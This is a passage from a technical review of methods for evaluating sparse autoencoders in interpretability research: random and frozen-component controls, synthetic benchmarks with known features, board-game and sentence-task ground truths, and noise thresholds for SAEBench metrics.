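Some other scores fall when the language model is random. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs on the trained Pythia-1B did much better on sparse probing and SCR than SAEs on the random version. The latter scored close to or below raw residual stream entries. Autointerp scores were only slightly higher for the trained model. Unlearning and feature absorption cannot be used in this control, because unlearning requires a model that can answer questions and feature absorption requires one that can spell.

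*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that SAEs also got high detection scores on a GPT-2 with random weights, but the latents did not recur when the team retrained the SAEs from different random starts.

Research on image models also shows that the result depends on the metric. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs on CLIP, a model of images and text, with an untrained SAE and with random activations. The paper's own matching scores and one existing metric were clearly lower for both controls. Another metric hardly changed on either image dataset, and a third failed on only one.

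### Freezing part of the SAE

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and removed learning from the SAE. They trained ordinary SAEs and three kinds of frozen control, which hold one part of the SAE at or near its random starting values:

- In the frozen decoder, every decoder direction keeps its random starting value, and only the encoder and biases learn.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
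- In the frozen encoder, the encoder weights stay random, so each latent responds to a random direction in the activations. Training can change only the threshold at which it fires and what it adds to the reconstruction.

The soft-frozen decoder came from an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of training, a JumpReLU SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most of its decoder directions were still close to where they started. The team suspected that SAEs reduce their error mainly by slightly adjusting random directions, a process known as lazy training.

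They trained the SAEs on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens of web text each time. The controls had the same data order and hyperparameters as the ordinary SAEs. The results below are for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 160:

| Score | Architecture | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
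| Explained variance | JumpReLU | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Explained variance | BatchTopK | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Autointerp | BatchTopK | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | JumpReLU | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | BatchTopK | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | BatchTopK | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| RAVEL | JumpReLU | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
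| RAVEL | BatchTopK | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The paper shows the two missing autointerp results in a chart, and roughly 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7, according to the text. Some latents in the controls had abstract descriptions, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals", but the team chose its examples from the highest-scoring latents.

The pattern was similar at other L0 values. At an L0 of 225, the BatchTopK SAE with a frozen decoder matched the trained SAE on single-latent probing, both scoring 0.70, while the version with a frozen encoder scored 0.65. At an L0 of 320, the SAE with a soft-frozen decoder scored 0.78 on RAVEL, higher than the trained SAE.

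The abstract says that the controls match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL). But the probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen decoder. No single BatchTopK control comes that close on both, since the frozen decoder scored 0.55 on RAVEL and the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.66 on probing. The JumpReLU soft-frozen decoder comes close on both, with 0.67 against 0.70 on probing and 0.74 against 0.72 on RAVEL.

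### How random the controls are

The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to the trained SAE on most scores, but it is only partly random. If $r$ is a latent's random starting direction and $\tau$ is the minimum cosine similarity, then at the limit its final direction is

$$d = \tau\, r + \sqrt{1-\tau^2}\; u$$

where $u$ is a direction at right angles to $r$ that training is free to choose. With $\tau = 0.8$, the learned component is 0.6 of the vector's length. A random direction in Gemma-2-2B's residual stream typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any given feature. Training could raise this to about 0.6, or thirty times as much, without breaking the constraint.

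Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that a given feature lies within the allowed range of any of the 73,728 latents is below $10^{-315}$. They treat this as formal evidence that an SAE can do well on these metrics without learning meaningful directions. The calculation rules out a cosine similarity of 1 but not one of 0.6, which may be enough for many tasks.

They also tried stricter limits. The next table puts those results for BatchTopK beside a fully frozen decoder with the same kind of random start, which amounts to a limit of 1:

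| Minimum cosine similarity | Largest learned component | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully trained) | No limit | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen decoder) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise how little probing and RAVEL change between 0.80 and 0.95. The largest change comes in the last step, where allowing a learned component of at most 0.31 raises explained variance from 0.43 to 0.69 and RAVEL from 0.56 to 0.68. A small amount of learning in the decoder therefore makes a large difference, so the soft-frozen decoder's success is poor evidence that SAEs could do without that learning.

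The same rows still show a problem with using RAVEL to establish that an SAE has recovered the model's features, because an SAE can score well even when its directions are badly wrong. With a limit of 0.95, a latent will typically be at least 70 degrees away from the feature it stands for, yet the SAE scores only 0.04 below a fully trained one.

Both decoder controls have a fully trained encoder, so freezing the decoder removes little of the learning that autointerp and sparse probing depend on. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the encoder learns to pick useful combinations from a rich random dictionary, though they do not claim to have confirmed this. The frozen encoder is the more relevant control for these scores. Its autointerp results are much worse than the trained SAE's. About 70% of its latents score 0.7 or less on a test where guessing gets 0.5.

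The sparse probing score falls less, from 0.72 to 0.64, partly because the test selects the best latent for each concept from tens of thousands. Some random directions will correlate with a concept by chance, and a larger dictionary contains more of them.

### Measuring the gap from the floor

A gap of 0.08 sounds small on a scale from 0 to 1, but guessing gets 0.5 on the probing tasks and an intervention that changes nothing gets about 0.5 on RAVEL. It is more informative to ask how much of the trained SAE's advantage over that floor the control keeps:

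$$\text{share kept} = \frac{S_{\text{control}} - S_{\text{floor}}}{S_{\text{trained}} - S_{\text{floor}}}$$

For the BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, this gives:

| Score | Floor | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0 | 92% | 67% | 56% |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.5 | 72% | 87% | 62% |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.5 | 64% | 85% | 66% |
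| RAVEL | about 0.5 | 104% | 25% | 64% |

On RAVEL, the frozen decoder loses three quarters of the advantage, so the score depends on learned decoder directions. Probing gives the weakest evidence of learning, because a dictionary of random directions keeps 85% or more of the advantage.

The floor also matters for the other layers. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the fully trained SAEs scored 0.51 on RAVEL and the controls scored between 0.49 and 0.51. The trained SAEs were barely better than doing nothing, so the controls could hardly do worse. The test therefore did not work at that layer, and the similar scores are not evidence of whether the SAEs learned features. Probing scores on layer 19 had more room to fall, and the gaps were larger, with 0.81 for the trained JumpReLU SAE and 0.74 for the best control.

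Korznikov and colleagues ran significance tests with three training runs of each SAE. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. Some of the 30 comparisons initialise the control in a weaker way. With only the initialisations the team recommends, the counts are 11 of 18 for probing and 10 of 18 for RAVEL. The soft-frozen decoder was never significantly worse on RAVEL. But with three runs, a real difference can easily fail to reach significance, so these results do not establish that the controls are as good as the fully trained SAE.

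Together, the experiments show that training an SAE adds something, but that several standard scores respond weakly to much of what it adds. The paper's conclusion moved in this direction, and the results support the later wording better. The February 2026 abstract said that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The ICML 2026 abstract concludes that current metrics are "insufficient to certify" that SAEs have learned meaningful features. The later text calls the findings a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

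### Running the controls on a new SAE

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three controls with the same data and hyperparameters as the SAE under test, then evaluating all four on every metric used to support the claim that the SAE's features are meaningful. They also recommend repeating the training with several random seeds where possible, and interpreting the gap between the SAE and the controls separately for each metric instead of giving a single pass-or-fail verdict.

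For the frozen decoder, the team recommends initializing with random directions drawn from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations. In the BatchTopK control, this raised explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57. It makes the control stronger but slightly less random, because the directions reflect some statistics of the data. The other two controls did better with directions drawn uniformly.

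A control can also fail to train. On Llama-3-8B, the JumpReLU frozen decoder with matched covariance had an explained variance of 0.000 and a probing accuracy of 0.5, so beating it would prove nothing. With a uniform start, the same control reached an explained variance of 0.29 and an accuracy of 0.69. It makes sense to check each control's explained variance first, try the other kind of start if it is near zero, and report the stronger version.

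The controls should have the same measured L0 as the SAE under test. A claim about a range of sparsity needs comparisons at more than one L0. Korznikov and colleagues used 80, 115, 160, 225 and 320. Someone with less compute could start with the L0 they plan to use, and add the two ends of the range if the gap between the SAE and the controls is small at that L0.

The most relevant control depends on the claim:

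| Claim | Most relevant control |
|---|---|
| The latents fire on meaningful patterns | Frozen encoder |
| The decoder directions are useful for changing the model | Frozen decoder, then soft-frozen at 0.8 and 0.95 |
| The latents reflect something the language model learned | The same SAE recipe on a model with random weights |

The last row requires a separate experiment, because all three frozen controls train on the activations of a fully trained language model. Reporting token entropy in that experiment would also help with autointerp, by showing whether a good average score comes mostly from latents for single tokens.

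A useful report gives the trained and control scores, their spread across seeds, the floor and the L0, as in this example: "At an L0 of 160, single-latent probing accuracy was 0.721 ± 0.026 for the trained SAE and 0.692 ± 0.014 for the frozen decoder, with guessing at 0.5. The control kept 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing." The gap between the two scores is about the same size as the spread between training runs, so it would be weak evidence of learned features even though the trained SAE has the higher average. Noise in the metric adds uncertainty, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* finds a good deal of noise in SAEBench.

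Training is the most time-consuming part of running these controls. Each SAE takes about twelve hours to train on one graphics processor, so training the SAE and each control with three seeds at one L0 takes 12 runs, or about 144 hours. All five L0 values would take about 720 hours. A researcher who has only downloaded an SAE may be unable to train a fair control, because that requires the original data and hyperparameters, which not every release includes.

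## Tests where the true features are known

Frozen controls can show that a score is too easy to reach, but not whether a given latent matches a feature of the model. To test that, researchers need known features to compare latents with. They can choose the features themselves, generate artificial activations from them and train an SAE on the result. They then know each feature's direction and when it fires, but no language model is involved. Alternatively, they can use a real model and a task so narrow that people know what the model has to track, such as where the pieces are on a chessboard. The activations are then real, but the known features include only the variables that someone thought to list.

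### How SynthSAEBench generates activations

Synthetic tests of SAEs used to be small, and each paper built its own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, offer a larger standard version. It has 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions. They start as random vectors of length 1, and a short optimisation then pushes them slightly apart. A program generates each activation in four steps:

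1. It draws which features fire. Some fire on up to 40% of samples and others on only 0.05%, and a weak random correlation makes certain features fire together more often than chance.
2. It gives each firing feature a strength, usually around 4 or 5.
3. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees. A feature such as "golden retriever" can fire only if its parent, "dog", does, and it is stronger when "dog" is stronger. At most one child of the same parent can fire at a time.
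4. It multiplies each active direction by its strength and adds up the results, along with a constant vector.

On average, 34 features are active. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect a language model always to have more features than its SAE has latents. Training one takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single graphics processor, so repeated runs are practical.

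### Scoring against the key

The main score for directions is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). An algorithm pairs latents with true features, one to one, so that the total similarity is as high as possible. With $L$ latents, $N$ features, decoder directions $d_j$ and true directions $f_i$, all of length 1,

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L,N)}\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{pairs}} |d_j \cdot f_i|$$

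With 4,096 latents, the average covers 4,096 pairs and leaves out the 12,288 unmatched features. An SAE could therefore get a perfect MCC after finding only a quarter of the features.

The other main score tests whether latents fire on the right samples. For each latent, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso find the true feature with the closest direction and treat the latent as a detector for it. If the latent fires on 90% of the samples where the feature is active, and 80% of its firings are correct, its F1 is 0.85. The SAE's score is the average F1 over all latents. Ten latents could all be good detectors of the same frequent feature, so the benchmark also reports uniqueness, the number of different features that the latents match divided by the number of latents.

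MCC depends on the decoder, while F1 depends largely on the encoder. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the two kinds of score can peak at different L0 values, so tuning an SAE for one may make the other worse.

### Results by architecture

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five architectures at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five training runs at each. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 although they reconstructed poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best explained variance but poor MCC and F1. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs were close to each other on every score. The spread between runs was usually too small to see on the charts.

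A Matching Pursuit SAE has no separate encoder. It chooses its latents one at a time. If $r_t$ is the part of the activation still unexplained after $t$ choices, starting from the activation itself, the SAE picks the latent whose direction has the largest dot product with $r_t$ and subtracts its contribution:

$$r_{t+1} = r_t - (d_l \cdot r_t)\,d_l$$

This is more flexible than an ordinary encoder, because each choice takes the earlier ones into account. To find out why Matching Pursuit gave better reconstruction, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. With fewer dimensions, the true directions overlap more. As the overlap grew, explained variance fell for the other architectures but rose for Matching Pursuit, even though its MCC and F1 fell. The Matching Pursuit SAE was apparently using accidental overlaps between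 features to lower its error, which it can do without learning the features. Nobody could run this experiment on a language model, because it requires knowing the true features and controlling how much they overlap.

SAEs also did worse than ordinary probes on this benchmark, where every feature is a single direction. The best SAEs had an average F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regression trained on the 4,096 most frequent features reached 0.974. Raising L0 did not close the gap, because it raised recall but lowered precision. SAE probes may lose to ordinary ones in other tests because the concepts there are not single directions in the model, but that cannot explain the gap on this benchmark.

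The comparison slightly favours the probes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the threshold for each probe that gave the highest F1 on validation data, but counted a latent as firing whenever its activation was above zero. Tuning the latents' thresholds too might close some of the gap by discarding weak false alarms. The probes also had labels for every feature, whereas SAEs are trained without labels.

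The ranking of Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs stayed the same when the team varied the strength of the correlations, the firing rates and the depth of the hierarchy. When feature strengths varied widely, MCC rose for every SAE and F1 fell, because a feature's direction is clear from its strong firings but its weak firings are hard to distinguish from interference. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not know why ordinary ReLU SAEs, which did badly on every score in the version with a deeper hierarchy, had the best MCC in this one.

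### A harder test in 100 dimensions

SAEs did much worse in a simpler synthetic test that Korznikov and colleagues ran before their frozen controls. The features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, which fired independently, with an average of 20 active at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the true values. A feature counted as recovered if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the direction of at least one latent.

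| Firing rates | Architecture | Explained variance | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | about 0.67 | almost none |
| Equal | TopK | – | 99.9% |
| Very unequal | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | about 0.71 | 7–9% |
| Very unequal | TopK | about 0.71 | 43% |

In the test with unequal firing rates, the most frequent features fire on about 6% of samples and the rarest on about 3 in a million. The SAEs recovered almost only the most frequent features. Matryoshka SAEs found a few more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most frequent.

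The percentages look less alarming if features are weighted by how often they fire. Under the distribution Korznikov and colleagues used, the most frequent 8% of features account for a little over half of all firings, and the most frequent 43% account for about 99%. If the recovered features are exactly the most frequent ones, TopK missed 57% of the features but only about 1% of the firings. That would be adequate for describing typical activations but not for auditing, because a feature for a rare and dangerous behaviour could easily be among the 57%.

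With unequal rates, all four architectures had an explained variance of about 0.71, although TopK had recovered about five times as many features as the others. Someone who saw only these scores would have had no reason to prefer TopK. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that it did better because it fixes the number of active latents on every sample, which leaves training less room to find other solutions. They also point out that mathematicians who study dictionary learning would expect the other three to fail, because a good reconstruction determines the dictionary only under fairly strong conditions.

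### Why the two tests give different pictures

Much of the difference comes from the number of dimensions. Two random directions in $D$ dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{D}$, which is 0.10 in 100 dimensions and 0.036 in 768. To see what this does to an encoder, suppose that it looks for feature $i$ by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's true direction:

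$$x \cdot f_i = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j\,(f_j \cdot f_i)$$

The sum is interference from the other active features. If $k$ features are active with about equal strength, the interference is typically $\sqrt{k/D}$ times that strength.

| | Dimensions | Typical overlap | Active features | Interference relative to a real firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | 100 | 0.10 | 20 | 0.45 |
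| SynthSAEBench | 768 | 0.036 | 34 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-2B, if 160 features are active | 2,304 | 0.021 | 160 | 0.26 |

At a ratio of 0.45, interference alone pushes about 40 of the 3,180 inactive features above the level of a typical real firing, twice the number of features that are really active. At 0.21, this rarely happens to even one feature. Korznikov and colleagues chose 32 features per dimension to match the proportions of real SAEs, but with so few dimensions, this produces far more interference than there probably is in Gemma-2-2B. SynthSAEBench comes closer to the interference in a real model, as long as the real model's features are spread out roughly at random.

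Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make a similar comparison using the largest overlap that each feature has with any other. The average is about 0.15 in their benchmark, and they estimate that a billion features would produce the same average in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. The same calculation gives about 0.36 for the 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions.

Interference gives an SAE many ways to reconstruct an activation fairly well using the wrong directions. The test in 100 dimensions can still be passed, since TopK found nearly every feature when the firing rates were equal.

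The scores are also calculated differently. Korznikov and colleagues count every true feature, so the rare ones lower the percentage. MCC on SynthSAEBench counts only as many features as the SAE has latents. A perfect SAE with 4,096 latents would score 1 by MCC and 25% by Korznikov and colleagues' method.

### How far the generator decides the winner

An appendix by Korznikov and colleagues reports what happened when they trained their four architectures on SynthSAEBench. They measured recovery by the average similarity between true directions and their nearest latents, without one-to-one pairing:

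| Architecture | Explained variance, L0 of 20 | Recovery, L0 of 20 | Explained variance, L0 of 100 | Recovery, L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

Matryoshka SAEs come last here, but they came first when the benchmark's designers, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, trained them on the same data. The two teams used different scores and training settings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the training loss to revive the many Matryoshka latents that stopped firing at a low L0, and adjusted the JumpReLU settings to suit synthetic data. They did not test plain TopK, so nobody has confirmed its lead under their settings. Until someone reconciles the two rankings, it would be unwise to choose an architecture based on either one.

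A small change in how the data are generated can reverse a result, even with the same SAE and training procedure. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) studies SAEs trained near the end of a network, where a matrix turns the hidden state into a score for each possible output. This matrix stretches some directions much more than others, and an SAE trained on the output scores will concentrate on those directions. Xiao and Wilson asked whether undoing the stretching before training helps.

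They generated data from 16 directions in eight dimensions, with the largest stretch 100 times the smallest. Undoing the stretching raised the average similarity between learned and true directions from 0.50 to 0.84 when they created the features before the stretching, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.48 when they created the features directly in the space of output scores. Whether undoing the stretching helped therefore depended on how they generated the features, so testing only one generator would have been misleading.

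Synthetic data can also test the theory of how SAEs fail. Mathematical analysis of two nested features, where one fires only if the other does, predicts that the best solution to the training objective merges them. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on nested features and found neither a merged dictionary nor a fully correct one, so the SAEs had not reached the predicted solution. The latents' best similarities with true features were mostly between 0.5 and 0.7. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, which is unsurprising because about ten times too many latents were active. The experiment covered only ten of 165 planned combinations of settings, so merging may well occur with other settings.

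### What a failure and a pass are worth

All of these generators build activations as sparse sums of fixed directions, so they assume the linear representation hypothesis. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat this as an advantage because SAEs are designed for exactly this situation. An SAE design that fails here is very unlikely to work on a language model, where the hypothesis may hold only in part.

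The argument works only if the generator is no harder than a real model in other respects. SynthSAEBench probably meets this condition, since its hierarchy and correlations are simpler than those of language, though nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they overlap. The test in 100 dimensions may not meet it, because a more realistic setting would have more dimensions and less interference, which would make it easier. This counts against the claim by Korznikov and colleagues that a more realistic setting would only be harder, since real features are correlated.

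Chanin and Garriga-Alonso go further and conclude that SAE architectures and training are the bottleneck, not the representation hypothesis. Their results show that current SAEs have a fault that would remain even if the hypothesis were exactly true, but they don't establish that it is true or that its failures add nothing to the problems SAEs have on language models.

Passing a synthetic test is weaker evidence than failing one, because a real model may contain things that no synthetic data generator includes, such as features that take up several dimensions. When Korznikov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the frozen controls scored close to the fully trained version, as they had for other architectures. The team concluded that TopK's success on synthetic data was an artefact of the simple set-up. That may be right, but if these metrics can't certify whether an SAE has found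 the features, as the team argues, then similar scores can't show that TopK failed to find them.

Synthetic tests are therefore best for ruling out designs and diagnosing faults. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using them for this and then testing on language models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* also uses SynthSAEBench to check the evaluation metrics themselves.

### Chess and Othello

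Board games give researchers known features, such as the positions of pieces, to look for in a real transformer. Before SAEBench, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained over 500 SAEs on a small model that had learned chess from 16 million human games, and over 500 more on a model that had learned Othello. The models were given only lists of moves, but the chess model makes a legal move 99.8% of the time, which would be very hard without tracking the pieces.

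For chess, the key has 768 entries, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares, such as "there is a white knight on f3". The team also listed properties that matter for strategy, such as a pinned piece. They used two scores:

- **Coverage** finds the best single latent for each entry, measured by F1, and averages over the key. A latent counts as on if its activation exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum.
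- **Board reconstruction** uses many latents together. On 1,000 games, the team identified latents that are at least 95% precise for some entry. On 1,000 other games, they predicted that an entry was true whenever one of its latents was on, and computed the F1 for the whole board.

The best results were:

| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
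| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The gap between the trained and random models is far larger here than for autointerp, where the scores often overlapped. Single-token latents helped the random models on autointerp, but they reveal little about the board after 20 moves. These scores are therefore good evidence that the SAEs captured something the model had learned. The team randomised only the language model, so the comparison doesn't show how well an SAE with frozen parts would do.

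The probes could read nearly all of the board linearly from the activations, so the test is fair. The SAEs captured much of the same information in a different form. A latent that fires only when a knight is on f3 and a pawn is on e4 is perfectly precise for both entries but misses every board where only one is true. If it fired on 32% of the boards with a knight on f3, its F1 for that entry would be 0.48, the average coverage for chess. Several such latents can together reconstruct the position well, so an SAE can contain the information without one latent for each fact.

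SAEs with 8,192 latents did as well as SAEs with 4,096 on the older scores, loss recovered and L0, but did better on the new ones, coverage and reconstruction.

Even in chess, researchers can define the true features in different terms from the ones the model uses. The latents mostly represented the board from the point of view of the player whose turn it was, as in "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned". Karvonen and colleagues avoided the problem by using only positions where white was about to move. If they had not known about it, they might have marked the SAE down for missing features that the model doesn't use. Such mistakes are harder to notice in ordinary language, where no rulebook lists the relevant facts.

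### Supervised dictionaries for a sentence task

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) extended the approach to language, using a task that researchers had already studied closely in GPT-2 small. In "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", the model should continue with "Anna". Three attributes describe each sentence: the name that receives the object (Anna), the repeated name (Tom), and the order in which the names first appear.

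With these labels, the team built a dictionary that has one direction for each possible value of each attribute. If $\bar{x}$ is the average activation on the task, then for this sentence

$$x \approx \bar{x} + u_{\text{receiver = Anna}} + u_{\text{repeated = Tom}} + u_{\text{order = Anna first}}$$

Three active features were enough to approximate the activations well. Replacing one of them, for example the direction for Anna with the direction for Maria, changed that attribute precisely. This shows that a good sparse dictionary exists for the task, so the lack of one can't explain why an SAE does badly.

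Makelov and colleagues compare how well an SAE and the supervised dictionary separate and control the attributes, so an SAE with different but equally useful latents would also score well. The tests measure usefulness on a task with a known best case, which is a weaker standard than recovering the same directions. The team reports that SAEs found interpretable features for the task, and that newer designs such as Gated and TopK SAEs were competitive with the supervised dictionary.

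### SAGE

To build the key for that task, Makelov and colleagues relied on an earlier study of how GPT-2 small solves it. Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE*, automate the process so that it can cover new tasks and larger models. They first find where the model uses an attribute by taking pairs of prompts that differ only in that attribute. For each connection between two parts of the model, they estimate how much the output would change if the connection carried its value from the other prompt:

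$$\Delta \approx (e' - e)\cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\nabla M(e) + \nabla M(e')\right)$$

Here $e$ and $e'$ are the connection's values on the two prompts, and $\nabla M$ is the gradient of how much more strongly the model predicts the right name than the wrong one. The team averages this over 250 pairs, keeps the connections with the largest effects, and fits a supervised dictionary there using 10,000 prompts.

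The important places are usually the outputs of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Training an SAE for each head would take a lot of compute, so Venhoff and colleagues reuse SAEs trained on the residual stream, to which the heads add their outputs. They take the latents active on the token, keep those whose directions align best with the head's output, and find the combination that reconstructs it most closely.

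On the sentence task, the supervised dictionary made the intended change in over 90% of cases. Two public SAEs for GPT-2 small, with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents, often failed to change the repeated name or the order even with 16 edits. In another task, the model has to continue a repeated pattern of names. On Gemma-2-2B, in one group of locations, Gemma Scope SAEs succeeded in 40% to 50% of cases with 16 edits. With only two edits, the SAE with 65,000 latents succeeded in about 25% of cases, and the one with 16,000 in about 5%. The supervised dictionary succeeded in over 80%.

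The wider SAE seems to have latents closer to individual names. The distance from the supervised dictionary overstates how bad the SAEs are, because the dictionary's directions come from thousands of labelled examples of the same task, while the SAEs have to work on all kinds of text. Using a residual stream SAE on the output of a single head may also reduce accuracy somewhat. Venhoff and colleagues respond that their results on the sentence task resemble those that Makelov and colleagues got from SAEs trained on general text at the exact locations. This is some reassurance for GPT-2 small, but they had no such comparison for Gemma-2-2B.

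## How large a difference between two SAEs must be to count

Suppose one SAE scores 0.72 on a probing test and another scores 0.74. The second may have better latents, or the gap may come from chance in the choice of test texts, the training of the probes, or the training of the SAEs. Researchers often use gaps this small to argue for a new SAE design, and later designs build on the winner, so a wrong benchmark result can mislead people for a long time.

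In May 2026, David Chanin tested how well SAEBench supports such comparisons, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Chanin had himself contributed the absorption metric to SAEBench. He asks for five properties in a metric:

- The score rises with the SAE's true quality, wherever true quality is known.
- The score rises as an SAE trains.
- The same SAE gets nearly the same score every time, whatever the random seed.
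- Different SAEs get scores that differ by much more than the metric's own jitter between checkpoints.
- The ranking of SAEs stays the same under settings that should be interchangeable, such as ablating 10 latents or 50.

Chanin ran three separate tests because no single group of SAEs can be used to test all five. The tests cover sparse probing, sae-probes, TPP, SCR, autointerp and RAVEL. He left out unlearning because it requires chat models.

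### Scoring one SAE five times

For the first test, Chanin ran each evaluation five times, changing only the random seed, on a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Karvonen and colleagues had required every metric in SAEBench to be deterministic, but fixing the seed only repeats the same random choices on every run.

| Metric | Average score | Deviation as a share of the average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
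|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.2% | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.3% | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, final score | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause score only | 0.676 | 2.8% | 0.019 | 0.075 |
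| SCR, top 10 latents | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, top 500 latents | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, top 10 latents | 0.025 | 39% | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP, top 50 latents | 0.094 | 23% | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, top 500 latents | 0.345 | 2.8% | 0.010 | 0.039 |

TPP is the noisiest metric relative to the size of its scores because they are close to zero when it ablates few latents. At the standard setting of 10 latents, the smallest reliable difference between two SAEs is larger than the score.

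In the RAVEL rows, the cause and isolation scores have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, but their average, the final score, has a standard deviation of only 0.001. The two errors must nearly cancel. Runs that change the chosen attribute more often apparently also disturb the other attributes more, so the final score is far more reliable than either of its parts.

### Deriving the threshold

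The last column of the table shows how far apart the scores of two SAEs, each scored once, must be before chance is an unlikely explanation. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the metric's noise. The difference $\Delta$ between two independent scores has variance $2\sigma^2$, so its standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. If $\sigma$ were known exactly, 95% of differences between equally good SAEs would be smaller than $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or about $2.77\sigma$.

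Chanin had only an estimate, $s$, from five runs, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from $0.6s$ to $2.9s$. He therefore replaces 1.96 with 2.776, the corresponding value of the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

If two SAEs score 0.094 and 0.150 on TPP with 50 latents, the second score is 60% higher, but the gap of 0.056 is below the threshold of 0.083, so the result does not show that the second SAE is better. A gap between 0.800 and 0.810 on sae-probes with five latents does count, because it exceeds the threshold of 0.008, even though it is barely more than 1% of the score.

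More runs lower the threshold. If the researcher averages $S$ runs of each SAE, it becomes

$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{2S-2}\; s\sqrt{2/S}$$

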